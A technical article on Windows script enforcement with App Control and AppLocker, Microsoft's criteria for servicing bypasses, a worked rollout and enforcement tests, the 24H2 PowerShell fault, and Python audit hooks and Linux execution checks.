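Servicing, in Microsoft's usage, means fixing a reported weakness through a security update or published guidance, most often in the monthly updates on the second Tuesday. In *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, which first appeared in September 2018, Microsoft explains how its security staff decide what to service. They ask two questions about each report:

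1. Does the flaw violate the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature?
2. Is the flaw severe enough?

If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to service the flaw where this is commercially reasonable. If either is no, by default it will only consider a fix for a future version of Windows. These are statements of intent, and Microsoft reserves the right to make exceptions in either direction.

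A security boundary separates code and data with different levels of trust. Microsoft lists ten, including those between users, between processes, and between the kernel and an ordinary program. A component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft has named it as one.

Security features add protection on top of the boundaries. Microsoft intends to service those meant to withstand a particular threat without built-in exceptions. By default, it does not service "defense-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder but have known limits.

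Microsoft lists App Control in the serviced group under its older name, Windows Defender Application Control. It is meant to allow only code that conforms to the device's policy to run, including scripts run by "enlightened Windows script hosts". Microsoft excludes bypasses that use applications the policy permits and bypasses that require administrative rights. A related feature, Windows Defender System Guard, is meant to stop improperly signed program files from running or loading. Its entry also excludes bypasses through permitted applications but does not mention administrative rights.

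AppLocker is in the defense-in-depth group. It is meant to prevent unauthorised applications from running, but Microsoft does not plan to fix bypasses of it and pays researchers no bounty for reporting them. Microsoft also says that AppLocker still receives security fixes, which is consistent with this policy if the fixes are for other kinds of flaw. For example, a bug in AppLocker that let one user read another user's files would violate the user boundary, so Microsoft would intend to fix it.

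Neither AMSI nor Constrained Language Mode appears in any of the tables. The App Control goal covers Constrained Language Mode indirectly, because PowerShell uses the mode to restrict scripts that the policy does not approve. No similar wording covers AMSI. It is not a boundary, and Microsoft has neither promised to service it as a security feature nor classed it as defense-in-depth.

#### Can a policy restrict a malicious administrator?

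In 2017, the PowerShell team advised using lockdown policies against malicious administrators. That advice is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's servicing criteria, which exclude every App Control bypass that needs administrative rights and describe administrators as in control of a device's security.

App Control constrains even an administrator's PowerShell prompt, and a signed policy prevents her from simply replacing the rules. But if she finds a flaw that lets an administrator defeat the policy, Microsoft doesn't promise to fix it. Organisations that want protection from their own administrators should therefore treat the policy as only an obstacle and limit who gets administrator rights.

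### Five hypothetical reports

Suppose that five people send Microsoft reports about fully updated machines. The table applies the criteria to each.

| What the reporter shows | What applies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Under App Control, PowerShell gives an ordinary user's unapproved script the full language because it misreads the answer from Windows | App Control's goal covers scripts in enlightened hosts | A security update, if the flaw is severe enough |
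| An approved Python interpreter runs a script that no rule covers | Python is a permitted application and does not check the policy | No security update |
| An ordinary user runs a program that AppLocker should have blocked | AppLocker is a defense-in-depth feature | No security update by default, perhaps a change in a later version |
| A local administrator turns off an unsigned App Control policy | The bypass requires administrative rights | No security update |
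| Code in a user's own PowerShell process stops AMSI from scanning it | No table includes AMSI, and the code never leaves its process | No commitment either way, and probably no security update |

The Python report is excluded even though it describes a complete bypass of the policy. The interpreter works as designed, and Windows correctly approves it. A Windows update alone could not add the missing check, because the interpreter would have to request it.

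The AppLocker report might still lead to a fix, because Microsoft can make exceptions. The sudden failure of a documented function is also an ordinary bug as well as a security problem. One example is the 2025 fault that let unapproved scripts run in Full Language mode on Windows 11 24H2. Still, an organisation that uses AppLocker has less reason to expect a fix than an App Control customer.

Small changes in the facts can move a report from one group to another. If the code in the last row could tamper with another user's process without authorisation, it would cross two of the listed boundaries, and Microsoft would intend to fix the flaw that allowed it. If an ordinary user could switch off the policy in the fourth row, the exclusion for administrators would no longer apply.

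Reports about approved modules are the hardest to sort. CVE-2018-0958 involved ScheduledJob, a Microsoft module that a normal policy permitted. Microsoft fixed it four months before first publishing the criteria. Their current wording would support treating it either as a bypass through a permitted application or as a failure by PowerShell, an enlightened host, to confine unapproved code. A flaw in a module that the organisation wrote itself is a clearer case, because Microsoft can't repair it.

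### Counting the fixes

CVE records show which bypasses Microsoft has treated as security flaws. The count below groups them by the year in the CVE number and gives a minimum for each of three years. It has no figures for 2017 or 2019 to 2024, though Microsoft may have fixed bypasses in those years.

| Year | Minimum number of CVEs | What the records call the affected product |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9 | Device Guard, in every case |
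| 2025 | 2 | Windows Defender Application Control; App Control for Business |
| 2026 | 1 | PowerShell 7.4 and 7.5 |

Four of the nine records for 2018 form a group. OpenCVE's *CVE-2018-0958* (2018) lists that flaw as distinct from CVE-2018-0854, CVE-2018-8129 and CVE-2018-8132. Aqua Security's *CVE-2018-8132* (2018) and the entry for CVE-2018-8129 in the Vulners vulnerability database repeat the short description of CVE-2018-0958, which does not identify the faulty component.

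The remaining five are more specific. Two are the PowerShell injection flaws, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2018-0884* (2018) attributes a third to an error in how Windows Script Host handled objects in memory. In the last two, Device Guard wrongly validated an untrusted file. Tenable's *CVE-2018-0966* gives no further detail, but FortiGuard Labs explains that CVE-2018-8449 could make an unsigned file appear to be signed. That flaw was in the check that every signer rule depends on, not in the script host or the approved programs.

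Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025) describes an April 2025 flaw in access control that allowed a local attacker to bypass the policy. MITRE's CVE record, *Windows App Control for Business Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), covers a June flaw that affected Windows 11 24H2 and Windows Server 2025.

These records are good evidence that App Control's enforcement has needed repairs over a long period and that Microsoft makes them. An organisation that installs a policy but neglects updates will keep flaws that attackers can read about. Even with the missing years filled in, the records couldn't show whether App Control is becoming safer, because the number of CVEs depends on several things besides the number of flaws.

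Microsoft's rules for assigning CVEs affect the count most. A bypass through a permitted program normally leads to a new block rule rather than a CVE, so a CVE count could miss all 19 programs and libraries that Microsoft added to its list between 2019 and 2022. It could also miss most AppLocker bypasses. A low count could mean that enforcement is sound, that researchers are looking elsewhere, or that they are finding bypasses Microsoft doesn't service.

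Inconsistent product names make the records hard to collect. A search for "App Control" would miss every 2018 record in the table. The title of CVE-2018-0958 mentions only Windows. The 2026 record refers to an unspecified security feature in PowerShell, so counting it as an application control bypass is a judgement call.

A count also gives equal weight to flaws that Microsoft scored very differently. Microsoft rated the effect of CVE-2018-0958 on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low. According to STAR Labs' *Microsoft PowerShell* (2026), it rated all three as high for the 2026 PowerShell flaw, although an attack required a user to do something and nobody had shown working attack code. An automated forecast in the same record put the chance of an attack within 30 days at about 0.5%.

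Databases that copy CVE records can also be wrong about fixes. The OpenCVE entry for CVE-2018-0958 lists no vendor fix, while the copy of Microsoft's advisory links to five updates. The fix for the 2026 flaw came in PowerShell 7.4.14 and 7.5.5, so an organisation that installed only Windows updates could still be running a vulnerable version.

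## Rolling out a policy and testing that it is enforced

Before an organisation can rely on a policy, it has to find out which of its own scripts the policy would break, and whether Windows actually enforces the rules. A rollout that answers both questions goes in this order:

1. List the scripts in use, including logon scripts, scheduled tasks and anything that management tools run.
2. Choose a rule for each script. Sign it, cover it with another kind of rule, or leave it unapproved if it works in Constrained Language Mode.
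3. Deploy the policy in audit mode to a pilot group.
4. Read the events and group them by script.
5. Correct the rules, and keep auditing until only expected events remain.
6. Enforce the policy in stages, starting with the pilot group.
7. Retest after every Windows update and every PowerShell update.

If the list of scripts is incomplete, the policy can block legitimate ones. *AppLocker script enforcement rules blocking legitimate internal administrative PowerShell scripts* (Dejong, 2026) describes a company whose new AppLocker rules stopped users from running untrusted scripts, as intended, but also blocked the helpdesk's logon scripts. The rules allowed scripts in the Program Files folder, but the helpdesk kept its scripts in a hidden network location, and the setup of new workstations stalled. Collecting event 4104 from script block logging on a sample of machines for a few weeks can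 help find scripts missing from the list.

For scripts that need approval, Microsoft recommends publisher rules and reserves path rules for cases such as unsigned in-house scripts that the organisation fully controls. In AppLocker, it is better to avoid a policy made up only of deny rules. Microsoft says PowerShell doesn't use Constrained Language Mode to enforce such a policy, and that before version 7.2 a setting in PowerShell itself could override the rules.

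### Audit mode and its events

Windows writes its audit records to several logs in Event Viewer, under Applications and Services Logs > Microsoft > Windows. App Control and AppLocker record script events in the same log but use different event IDs.

| Policy and file type | Log | Event in audit mode | Event when enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Control, programs and libraries | CodeIntegrity, Operational | 3076 | 3077 |
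| App Control, scripts and installers | AppLocker, MSI and Script | 8028 | 8029 |
| AppLocker, programs and libraries | AppLocker, EXE and DLL | 8003 | 8004 |
| AppLocker, scripts and installers | AppLocker, MSI and Script | 8006 | 8007 |

Program events matter even in a project about scripts, because a script often fails when Windows blocks something it starts. A contributor to the forum thread *applocker on windows home* notes that AppLocker usually blocks libraries silently, so event 8004 may be the only sign of the cause.

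An event such as 8028 identifies a script but not the lines that would fail. When an App Control policy is in audit mode, PowerShell 7.4 and later add that detail by logging a message for each restriction that enforcement would impose, while letting the script continue. For example, the unapproved disk-space script from the earlier example would still print its rounded figure, and the log would show that its call to System.Math would have failed under enforcement. Windows PowerShell 5.1 lacks this feature, but an administrator can get the messages for a 5.1 script by running it in version 7.4 during the audit, if the script works in both.

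Microsoft's pages disagree about which language mode scripts run in under an audit policy. One says a file runs in Full Language Mode with no restrictions, while another says an unapproved script runs in Constrained Language Mode without errors. The script finishes either way, but the value of the LanguageMode property would differ, so administrators should not use that property to test a policy that is still in audit mode. They should also audit with a current version of PowerShell, since Microsoft's *What's New in PowerShell 7.5* lists fixes for four regressions that the logging feature had introduced.

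#### Two surprises

Audit mode can change how some script hosts behave from the first day. For example, HTML applications stop working, and an audit policy can put PowerShell prompts into Constrained Language Mode on machines that already enforce another policy. The pilot group should therefore include people whose work involves typing PowerShell commands and anyone who still uses an HTML application. If either group reports problems during the audit, the audit policy is the likely cause.

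Microsoft documents that a script may have run despite a "blocked" event. If event 8029 was logged for a VBScript file, nothing ran, but a PowerShell file may have run to the end in Constrained Language Mode. Searching for event 8029 alone would therefore overstate how much the policy prevented, so an investigator should also look for the script in the script block log.

### What management tools need

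Remote administration tools tend to produce many of the audit events because they constantly run PowerShell scripts and often generate them at run time.

Under Constrained Language Mode, Microsoft Defender for Endpoint needs sensor version 10.8804 or later. The sensor setting ConstrainedLanguageCompatible adapts Defender's PowerShell calls to this mode, but its built-in scripts still need a signer rule to run with the full language. In Microsoft's sample policy, the signer appears in three lists: all signers, signers allowed for user-mode code, and CiSigners. An organisation that signs its policy has to sign it again after adding the signer. Microsoft advises trying the change on a pilot group first.

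Ansible can manage Windows machines under App Control starting with version 2.19, used with version 3.1.0 of its Windows collection, though Ansible's documentation still labels this support experimental. It requires at least Windows Server 2019 or Windows 10 version 1803, and a policy that covers user-mode code, leaves script enforcement on and turns on option 19, which covers dynamic .NET code. On Windows Server 2019 and 2022, option 19 takes effect even in audit mode, so a policy meant only for auditing can still block dynamic .NET code.

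The organisation must also sign Ansible's scripts. Ansible supplies a function for this, which it labels a technical preview, and by default the function signs every module in a collection, even those that could give a caller a way to run arbitrary code. Ansible recommends leaving out modules that nobody needs. It also recommends a signed policy, because it usually works as an administrator and one of its own tasks could otherwise remove the policy. Some modules behave differently afterwards:

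- `win_shell` always runs its code in Constrained Language Mode.
- `win_powershell` and `script` do the same unless the script is signed.
- `win_command` can start only programs that the policy trusts.
- `win_updates` does not work at all, so the organisation needs another way to install Windows updates on those machines.

A signed script can also lose its approval if deployment changes the file. For example, if Ansible's file lookup strips the final line break, the signature no longer matches.

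An approved script fails if it contains the common `[CmdletBinding()]` declaration and somebody starts it with PowerShell's `-File` option. This is because PowerShell treats the script as dot-sourced into the constrained session, which runs in a different language mode from the script. Nerdio, which makes software for managing virtual desktops, shows this happening in February 2026 to two scripts with trusted signatures that ran without trouble on their own. According to a user in *V4.0.6*, a thread on the forum of PSAppDeployToolkit, a tool for installing software, Microsoft has called this behaviour intended. A participant in *V4.0.5* explains that the toolkit doesn't support Constrained Language Mode and never will, so administrators have to exempt the folder it runs from. That folder has to be one that ordinary users can't write to.

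### A worked rollout

Suppose a company has 600 Windows laptops and wants an App Control policy that covers scripts. The numbers in this example are invented, but their proportions show which steps take the most work.

The inventory lists 180 scripts. Staff no longer use 40 of them, so the company deletes those. Of the remaining 140, 10 are VBScript files, which all need approval because Windows Script Host blocks unapproved scripts. The other 130 are PowerShell scripts. In testing, 78 of these work in Constrained Language Mode, some after small edits, so the company leaves them unapproved. It reviews and signs the other 52 and the 10 VBScript files, which makes 62 approved scripts.

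The company then deploys the policy in audit mode to 30 laptops in several departments. It audits for five weeks so that the trial includes the end of a month, when the finance department runs scripts that nobody uses at other times. The log fills with thousands of 8028 events, but they concern only 95 different scripts:

| Scripts in the audit events | Number | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
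| Known scripts that it left unapproved | 71 | Nothing, since they work in the constrained mode |
| Signed scripts that somebody edited afterwards | 9 | Reviews the edits and signs them again |
| Scripts from a management tool | 11 | Adds a narrow signer rule |
| Month-end scripts missing from the list | 2 | Reviews and signs them |
| Scripts that nobody recognises | 2 | Investigates before doing anything else |

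Only 24 of the 95 scripts need attention. The number of events would have been a poor guide to a script's importance, because a harmless script that runs every ten minutes produces far more events than a month-end script that the business can't do without. The two unknown scripts might be a forgotten utility or an intruder's tool, so approving them just to quieten the log would be a serious mistake.

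After the corrections, the company audits for another week and sees only scripts it expects. It then enforces the policy on the 30 pilot laptops, waits two weeks, and extends it to 150 laptops and then to all 600. At each stage it keeps a list of broken tasks and stops the rollout if the list grows faster than staff can repair the rules. It also keeps the previous version of the policy ready to redeploy. Since anyone who can change the policy can defeat it, the same few people should control both versions.

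Under enforcement, the 78 unapproved PowerShell scripts work only if PowerShell runs them in Constrained Language Mode. PowerShell 7.3 and later can refuse to run a script when Windows returns "blocked", so the company has to test some of these scripts in each version that its staff use.

### The Windows 11 24H2 failure

A policy can pass through all these stages and later stop working because of a Windows upgrade. This happened to AppLocker users who moved to Windows 11 24H2 or Windows Server 2025.

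The first public report seems to have come from a user called CFou on a Stack Exchange site, according to Neowin's *Admins find Windows 11 24H2 PowerShell AppLocker/WDAC script enforcement broken for months*. *powershell constrained language mode doesnt work within scripts* is a copy of the thread. CFou's AppLocker policy allowed only scripts signed by the company. At the prompt, PowerShell correctly reported Constrained Language Mode and rejected a call to a .NET method. When CFou put the same two lines in an unsigned script file, PowerShell ran them in Full Language Mode.

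CFou checked the rules with Test-AppLockerPolicy, which shows what a policy would decide about a file, and got "DeniedByDefault". After CFou added a rule that denied all scripts to everyone, the command returned "Denied", but the script still ran in Full Language mode. The policy was correct and Windows evaluated it correctly, but PowerShell did not apply the result to script files.

Another participant reproduced the fault on a clean installation of 24H2 with the February 2025 updates and only the default AppLocker script rules, set to enforce. A clean installation of the previous release, 23H2, worked properly with Windows PowerShell 5.1.

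#### The cause

Patch My PC, which makes software for updating computers, traced the fault to PowerShell's main library, System.Management.Automation.dll. Its testers replaced the 24H2 copy with the one from 23H2, and scripts ran in Constrained Language Mode again. They then compared the code of the two versions.

PowerShell chooses the language mode separately for the session and for each script file. For the session, it still tried its temporary test files, found that AppLocker blocked them, and constrained the prompt. For script files, the 24H2 version began calling WldpCanExecuteFile, the newer of the two Windows calls. If that call returned "allowed", PowerShell used Full Language Mode and skipped the older check that would have taken AppLocker into account. The call probably returned "allowed" because these machines had no App Control policy to forbid the file. When CFou added one,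 the unsigned script ran in Constrained Language Mode.

PowerShell 7.4 had the same fault even on 23H2 because it already used the newer call there. Windows PowerShell began to use that call only with 24H2, so the two engines gave different results on 23H2.

#### The fix and the missing notice

Microsoft repaired the two engines separately. For PowerShell 7, the change has the title "Fallback to AppLocker after WldpCanExecuteFile" and makes PowerShell consult AppLocker after the newer call. Microsoft lists it for the 7.5 series as pull request 25305, a pull request being a proposed change to a project's source code. The same title appears under other numbers for other series:

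- **7.4.10:** number 25229, in the notes reposted as *PowerShell 7.4.10 has been released*.
- **7.5.1:** number 25305, in *PowerShell 7.5.1 has been released*.
- **7.6:** number 24912, according to Born City's *Windows 11 24H2*.

The Windows security update of 13 May 2025, KB5058411, seems to have fixed the fault for Windows PowerShell 5.1. Patch My PC tested that build and found that scripts were constrained again. It reports that Microsoft changed Windows rather than PowerShell, so that WldpCanExecuteFile now returns "require sandbox" for a script that AppLocker restricts.

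Microsoft's notes for the update do not mention any of this. Microsoft's *May 13, 2025—KB5058411 (OS Build 26100.4061)* (2025) lists fixes for a muted microphone and an eye-control app, along with a change to startup security. The longer notes for Windows Server and those for the April preview that the update incorporates also list no fix for AppLocker or PowerShell. The summary table in Microsoft's list of resolved 24H2 issues includes a problem with wallpaper programs but not this one. On the same day, Microsoft released a separate update for machines that install patches without restarting and warned that it might need a restart if PowerShell was open (Microsoft, 2025). That would fit a repair to PowerShell, but the notice does not identify what the update fixed.

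The fault was present by February 2025 and possibly since 24H2's public release in October 2024, so some organisations may have lacked the protection for seven months. Patch My PC published its account on 27 April 2025, about two weeks before the fix. An administrator who relied on Microsoft's release notes would not have learned about the failure or the fix.

#### Does PowerShell 5.1 use the newer call?

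Microsoft states that Windows PowerShell 5.1 doesn't support WldpCanExecuteFile, but Patch My PC found that on 24H2, 5.1 checks whether Windows offers the function and uses it if so. The company says it inferred this partly from reverse engineering, but two other findings would be hard to explain if 5.1 never called the function. Replacing one PowerShell library removed the fault, and a later change in what the function returns also fixed it.

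Microsoft's statement probably describes 5.1 as it was before 24H2. The behaviour changed but the version number did not, so administrators should record the Windows build next to the PowerShell version in their test results. If a policy forbids a file outright, 5.1 would run the file in Constrained Language Mode, according to Microsoft's page. If 5.1 on 24H2 handles the newer answers as Patch My PC describes, it would refuse the file.

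### A short test for each engine

CFou's two lines make a good test, because they are harmless and behave differently in the two modes:

```powershell
$ExecutionContext.SessionState.LanguageMode
[System.Console]::WriteLine("Hello")
```

An administrator can test enforcement with two commands, `$ExecutionContext.SessionState.LanguageMode` and `[Console]::WriteLine("Hello")`. The administrator types them at the prompt, then runs them from two script files, one that the policy approves and one that it doesn't. In Full Language Mode, the commands print "FullLanguage" and "Hello". In Constrained Language Mode, they print "ConstrainedLanguage" and an error. The policy has to be enforced, not in audit mode, and the tester should use an ordinary account because AppLocker's default rules exempt administrators.

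| Engine | Typed commands | Approved file | Unapproved file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows PowerShell 5.1 on Windows 11 23H2 or earlier | Constrained | Full | Constrained |
| Windows PowerShell 5.1 on Windows 11 24H2 or Windows Server 2025 | Constrained | Full | Constrained, or possibly refused |
| PowerShell 7.3 or later | Constrained | Full | Constrained, or refused if Windows returns "blocked" |

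Each wrong result has different possible causes. If typed commands run in Full Language mode, PowerShell has not detected an active policy, or option 11 has turned script enforcement off. If the unapproved file prints "FullLanguage", either the machine has the 24H2 fault or a rule accidentally allows the file, such as a path rule for the folder where the tester saved it.

When an approved file runs in Constrained Language Mode, the cause is usually that its rule doesn't match. CFou found that signed scripts ran constrained with both AppLocker and App Control in force, although both policies trusted the signer. The thread contains no explanation, but one possible cause is a root certificate missing from the device's trusted store.

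All three tests are necessary. Someone who tried only the prompt in early 2025 would have seen Constrained Language Mode and concluded that AppLocker was protecting the machine. Testing only the unapproved file doesn't show whether approved scripts still work. The company in the example, with two Windows releases and two PowerShell engines, would run twelve tests after each update, and a scheduled task could do most of them. If its management tool starts scripts with the `-File` option, the company should also test an approved script that contains `[CmdletBinding()]`, started the same way.

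### Official guidance

Australian Cyber Security Centre (2022) gives small businesses a worked example of using App Control through Intune, Microsoft's device management service. The example enforces the policy immediately, but the guide advises organisations to consider audit mode first and to write explicit rules for any important program that the policy would block. After enforcement, it tells them to try running a harmless script that the policy doesn't trust, a simple form of the unapproved-file test.

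The example allows software that Microsoft's reputation service rates as trustworthy, so a small business does not have to keep its own list. For that reason, the Centre states that the example does not meet the Essential Eight. The first maturity level, from which the Centre adapted the example, requires organisations to prevent programs, libraries, scripts, installers and HTML applications from running in users' profile folders and in the temporary folders of the operating system, browsers and email programs. To test against this requirement, an organisation should put its unapproved test files in those folders, including a Downloads folder.

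The word "prevent" in the requirement is hard to apply to PowerShell, because an unapproved script still runs in Constrained Language Mode and can copy or delete the user's files. A literal reading would require PowerShell to refuse the script, as Windows Script Host does. An organisation that has to prove compliance should ask its assessor whether Constrained Language Mode is enough.

Running a script, as the Centre advises, also catches faults that a review of settings would miss. STIG Viewer (2026), a website that republishes US Defense Department security checklists, describes a check for Windows 11 in which the reviewer exports the effective AppLocker policy and reads it. This is a sensible way to find a missing or careless rule, but on an affected 24H2 machine the exported policy would have looked correct, just as Test-AppLockerPolicy returned the right result for CFou while the script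 ran in Full Language mode.

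## Making Python ask for permission before it runs code

Python runs on many operating systems, and its developers can't know which policy, if any, an organisation uses. Since version 3.8, Python has therefore let organisations attach their own checks. More recently, the Linux kernel added a way for any interpreter to check whether a file may run. Both features do nothing until somebody writes code that uses them.

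### The attack that PEP 551 described

Python's developers discuss changes in numbered documents called Python Enhancement Proposals, or PEPs. In PEP 551, from 2017, Dower described an attack that uses a single command to start Python and give it a short program as text. That program downloads a second program in an encoding that hides its wording, decodes it in memory and runs it.

Dower explained why the usual defences would miss this. Malware scanners look for recognisable code in network traffic or on disk, and the encoding often disguises it. File permissions have no effect because the attack opens no file. A list of approved applications doesn't help if the organisation has approved Python for other work. Automated logging doesn't help either on a machine where Python normally connects to the internet.

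Dower pointed to PowerShell as a scripting engine that had already dealt with these problems. Its script block logging would record the decoded program, and AMSI would let the antivirus product scan it. Python at the time had what he called a "complete lack of internal auditing".

Dower thought preventing malicious use was valuable, detecting it was more important, and detecting attempts to avoid detection was most important. He assumed some attackers would get in whatever the defenders did, so defenders would need a record of what happened. App Control's main job, by contrast, is to refuse unapproved code.

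The Python developers later split the proposal in two. The programming interfaces went into PEP 578, which became part of Python 3.8. PEP 551 kept the advice to administrators, but it has since been withdrawn, with a notice advising readers to consult their own security experts. Every current version of Python therefore contains the mechanisms, but no official guide explains how to set them up.

### Audit hooks

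An audit hook is a function that Python calls when it is about to do something sensitive. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) lists the operations that should trigger such a call, known as an event. They include compiling code, importing a module, opening a file, connecting to a network address and loading a compiled library through ctypes, the module that lets Python code call Windows or Linux interfaces directly. Each event has a name and details such as the text of the code or the network address.

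The hook can record the event and let Python continue, raise an error that stops the operation, or end the process. If an organisation attaches several hooks, Python calls them in order, and an error in one prevents the later ones from running.

This script uses the same harmless joining trick as the earlier PowerShell example:

```python
text = "print('Meeting " + "at noon')"
exec(text)
```

Python raises one compile event for the file and another when `exec` receives the joined text. The second event contains `print('Meeting at noon')` in one piece, so a hook that passed the text of compile events to AMSI would give the antivirus product the same plain code that PowerShell supplies. The hook would also catch the second program in Dower's attack after it was decoded and before it ran.

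The events alone have little effect on Python's speed. Dower reported that most of Python's standard benchmarks ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower with the events added and no hooks attached. A hook that an organisation attaches can add further delay, depending on what its code does.

In their conference talk *Auditing hooks and security transparency for CPython*, Dower and Heimes (2019) advised logging events in preference to stopping them. CPython is the standard Python interpreter, and Heimes had the final say on whether Python adopted PEP 578. They also warned against filtering the log early, because an event that looks harmless may later explain an attack. If a hook does stop an operation, it should log the event first. Otherwise the administrator finds that a process has vanished, with no record of why.

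Logs can also reveal tampering. Importing a module from source normally produces an import event, a call to open the file and a compile event. According to Dower, attempts to avoid auditing often suppress some but not all of these, so an import without a compile event may deserve investigation. Ordinary Python also produces many such imports because it saves and reuses compiled copies of modules, so this warning sign is only useful if the organisation has turned off this caching.

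### Checking files that Python opens as code

Python raises a compilation event only after it has read the code. An organisation can check a file earlier by using the second mechanism, the `io.open_code` function. The interpreter calls this function to open files that it will run or import, and uses the ordinary `open` function for data. Python can therefore distinguish code from data when it opens a file, which the kernel cannot do.

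By default, `open_code` just opens the file. An organisation can attach a handler that receives the file's path and returns the contents or raises an error. The handler might check the file's permissions, compare its hash with an approved list or verify a signature. If it reads the whole file into memory, checks that copy and passes the same copy to Python, nobody can swap the contents between the check and the execution.

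The handler covers only code that comes from files. Text passed to `compile`, `exec` or `eval` doesn't go through it, so an organisation that wants to trace everything Python executes also needs an audit hook. Files that Python opens as data also bypass the handler, even when loading them can run code. A library author can cause this by mistakenly calling `open` where `open_code` was appropriate. Dower considers that a bug when it happens in CPython or its standard library. Third-party libraries may not treat it as one, so an organisation that relies on the handler has to check the ones it uses.

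### Why the checks must be in place before Python starts

Any Python script can attach an audit hook in one line, which is convenient for testing but gives weak protection. Python runs other code before the script starts, including standard library modules and any instructions in configuration files on its search path. An attacker who can alter one of these files can run code before the hook exists. A hook attached this way also covers only one interpreter, and a process can contain several.

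A native hook, written in a compiled language such as C, avoids these problems. The program that starts Python attaches the hook before initialising the interpreter, so no Python code can run first. The hook applies to every interpreter in the process, and Python offers no way to remove it. It can also block any later attempt to add another hook. Code that can alter the process's memory could still interfere with it, as it can with AMSI.

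Only native code can attach a handler to `open_code`, and Python accepts only one. Dower therefore suggested that even organisations that don't want to check files should attach a handler that approves everything, so that an attacker can't attach one later.

The developers also considered putting the audit functions in a small separate module called `audit`. Dower rejected this because an attacker could substitute a dummy module of the same name and silence every event. The functions went into `sys` instead, which is so central to Python that a convincing replacement would be much harder to write.

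### A restricted way to start Python

The standard python.exe attaches no hooks before starting the interpreter, so an organisation that wants native hooks needs a different program to launch Python. Dower published sample code for one called spython, which official Python releases don't include. He expected administrators to write their own version, connected to the security tools they already use, and to keep the standard python.exe off production machines.

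Spython requires a script file as its first argument and accepts no options before it. This blocks the option that runs a named module and the one that runs text from the command line, which Dower's example attack needs. Users also can't run code by piping in text from another program. Spython ignores Python's environment variables, so a user can't use them to change its behaviour. The sample still allows interactive use for demonstration, though Dower advised against allowing it on restricted machines.

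While a script runs, spython logs every event and blocks a few operations. It refuses to import files without the .py extension, which excludes saved compiled copies. It stops Python's standard routine for loading pickles (stored Python objects) from looking up functions and classes. It also blocks `os.system`, which passes a line of text to the system's command shell, but allows the `subprocess` module to start a shell. Dower explained that an attacker can more easily trick a running program into calling a function that takes one piece of text than one with several settings, and that legitimate programs have many uses for `subprocess`. A determined attacker can therefore still use the shell, but spython logs its use.

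#### Spython on Windows and Linux

On Windows, a .py file can't contain a digital signature as a .exe file can. Instead, its hash can be listed in a signed catalog, a separate file that covers many other files. According to Dower and Heimes, the standard Python installers already included a catalog for all uncompiled files. Their version of spython passed each script's open handle to WinVerifyTrust, which Windows also uses for other script signatures, and refused files that the catalog didn't cover. PEP 551 named Device Guard, now App Control, as another possible way to decide whether a file may run. A version of spython written today could call WldpCanExecuteFile, which would make Python an enlightened script host.

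If the administrator of the example laptop approved such a program and blocked the standard python.exe, the unapproved script that copied a spreadsheet would no longer run, because its hash is not in any trusted catalog. The event log would record the attempt. Passing the same code on the command line would also fail. Users could still get around the policy through an approved script that runs text they supply, as they could with the company's reporting module in PowerShell, but the log would contain that text.

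Spython can only run a script or refuse it. Python has no counterpart to Constrained Language Mode because attempts to confine Python code from inside the interpreter have failed. An organisation therefore can't leave its simpler scripts unapproved and let them run with restrictions. If the company in the rollout example used Python for its 78 unapproved scripts, it would have to approve all of them.

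For Linux, Dower and Heimes showed a simple handler that refuses files on noexec parts of the disk and compares each remaining file's hash with one stored in the file's extended attributes (small labels that Linux can attach to a file). Spython couldn't start until an administrator had labelled the standard library. They also noted that ordinary file permissions govern the type of label used in the demonstration, so a user who can edit a script can probably relabel it, and that building a container image can lose the labels. To address the problems with labels, they proposed a protected type of label, signed hashes and a filter that stops the process from changing labels. Another weakness they listed was that code can get into the process without passing through `open_code`, for example when an environment variable causes Linux to load a native library.

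### The Linux check

A kernel-level check would save each organisation from inventing its own labels. Salaün wrote 23 versions of his patches for one between December 2018 and December 2024. Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference list four earlier designs, including a flag for opening files and a new system call. Kees Cook (2025), a kernel maintainer, submitted the final design in January 2025, and it went into Linux 6.14. The Linux distribution openEuler has also prepared patches to add the file check to its own kernel.

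The new feature is a flag called AT_EXECVE_CHECK for the system call `execveat`, which programs ordinarily use to run a file. With the flag, the kernel does the same checks and reports whether it would allow the file to run, but doesn't run it. An interpreter can therefore check a script that it has open and act on the result, much as PowerShell does with WldpCanExecuteFile.

Ts'o, another kernel developer, asked why an interpreter couldn't just look at the file's permissions. In the discussion of a later patch, Salaün (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* answered that the existing permission calls cover only permissions and mount options such as noexec. The new flag also covers security modules, kernel extensions such as SELinux that enforce an organisation's own rules.

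#### Two settings for each process

Many scripts on Linux work today without being marked as executable, so an interpreter that enforced every answer would break them. The kernel developers therefore added two settings that a service manager, container system or login session can turn on for the processes it starts. SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE restricts script files, and SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE denies interactive code. The Linux kernel documentation describes what an interpreter should do in each of the four combinations:

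| Restrict files | Deny interactive code | What the interpreter should do | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run everything, but still make the check | Ordinary systems, and preparation for stricter settings |
| On | Off | Run only files that pass; accept typed commands | Sessions whose users are trusted but might run a bad script by mistake |
| Off | On | Run any file; refuse typed commands | Services that verify their scripts by other means but don't yet have the right file permissions |
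| On | On | Run only files that pass; refuse typed commands | System services that need only trusted scripts |

The combination in the first row works like audit mode, because administrators can use the kernel's records of the checks to find scripts that would fail later. Each setting has a lock, which the documentation recommends turning on everywhere except in test environments. The documentation also warns interpreter developers not to let a user's own configuration disable the checks. PowerShell's undocumented environment variable had the same weakness when administrators tried to use it for enforcement.

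Salaün's *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)* (2024) applied this to the ways of starting Python. Running a script directly, passing its name to Python, redirecting the file into Python's standard input and running it as a module should all have the same result. On a secure system, Python should refuse code given on the command line, piped from another program or typed at the prompt, because the code's origin is unknown.

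#### Which interpreters honour the settings

In 2026, no widely used interpreter seems to honour the settings in its standard release. The current Linux kernel documentation refers developers to `inc`, a sample toy interpreter included with the kernel. For Python, Salaün's letter linked to a proof of concept that added an earlier version of the check to spython.

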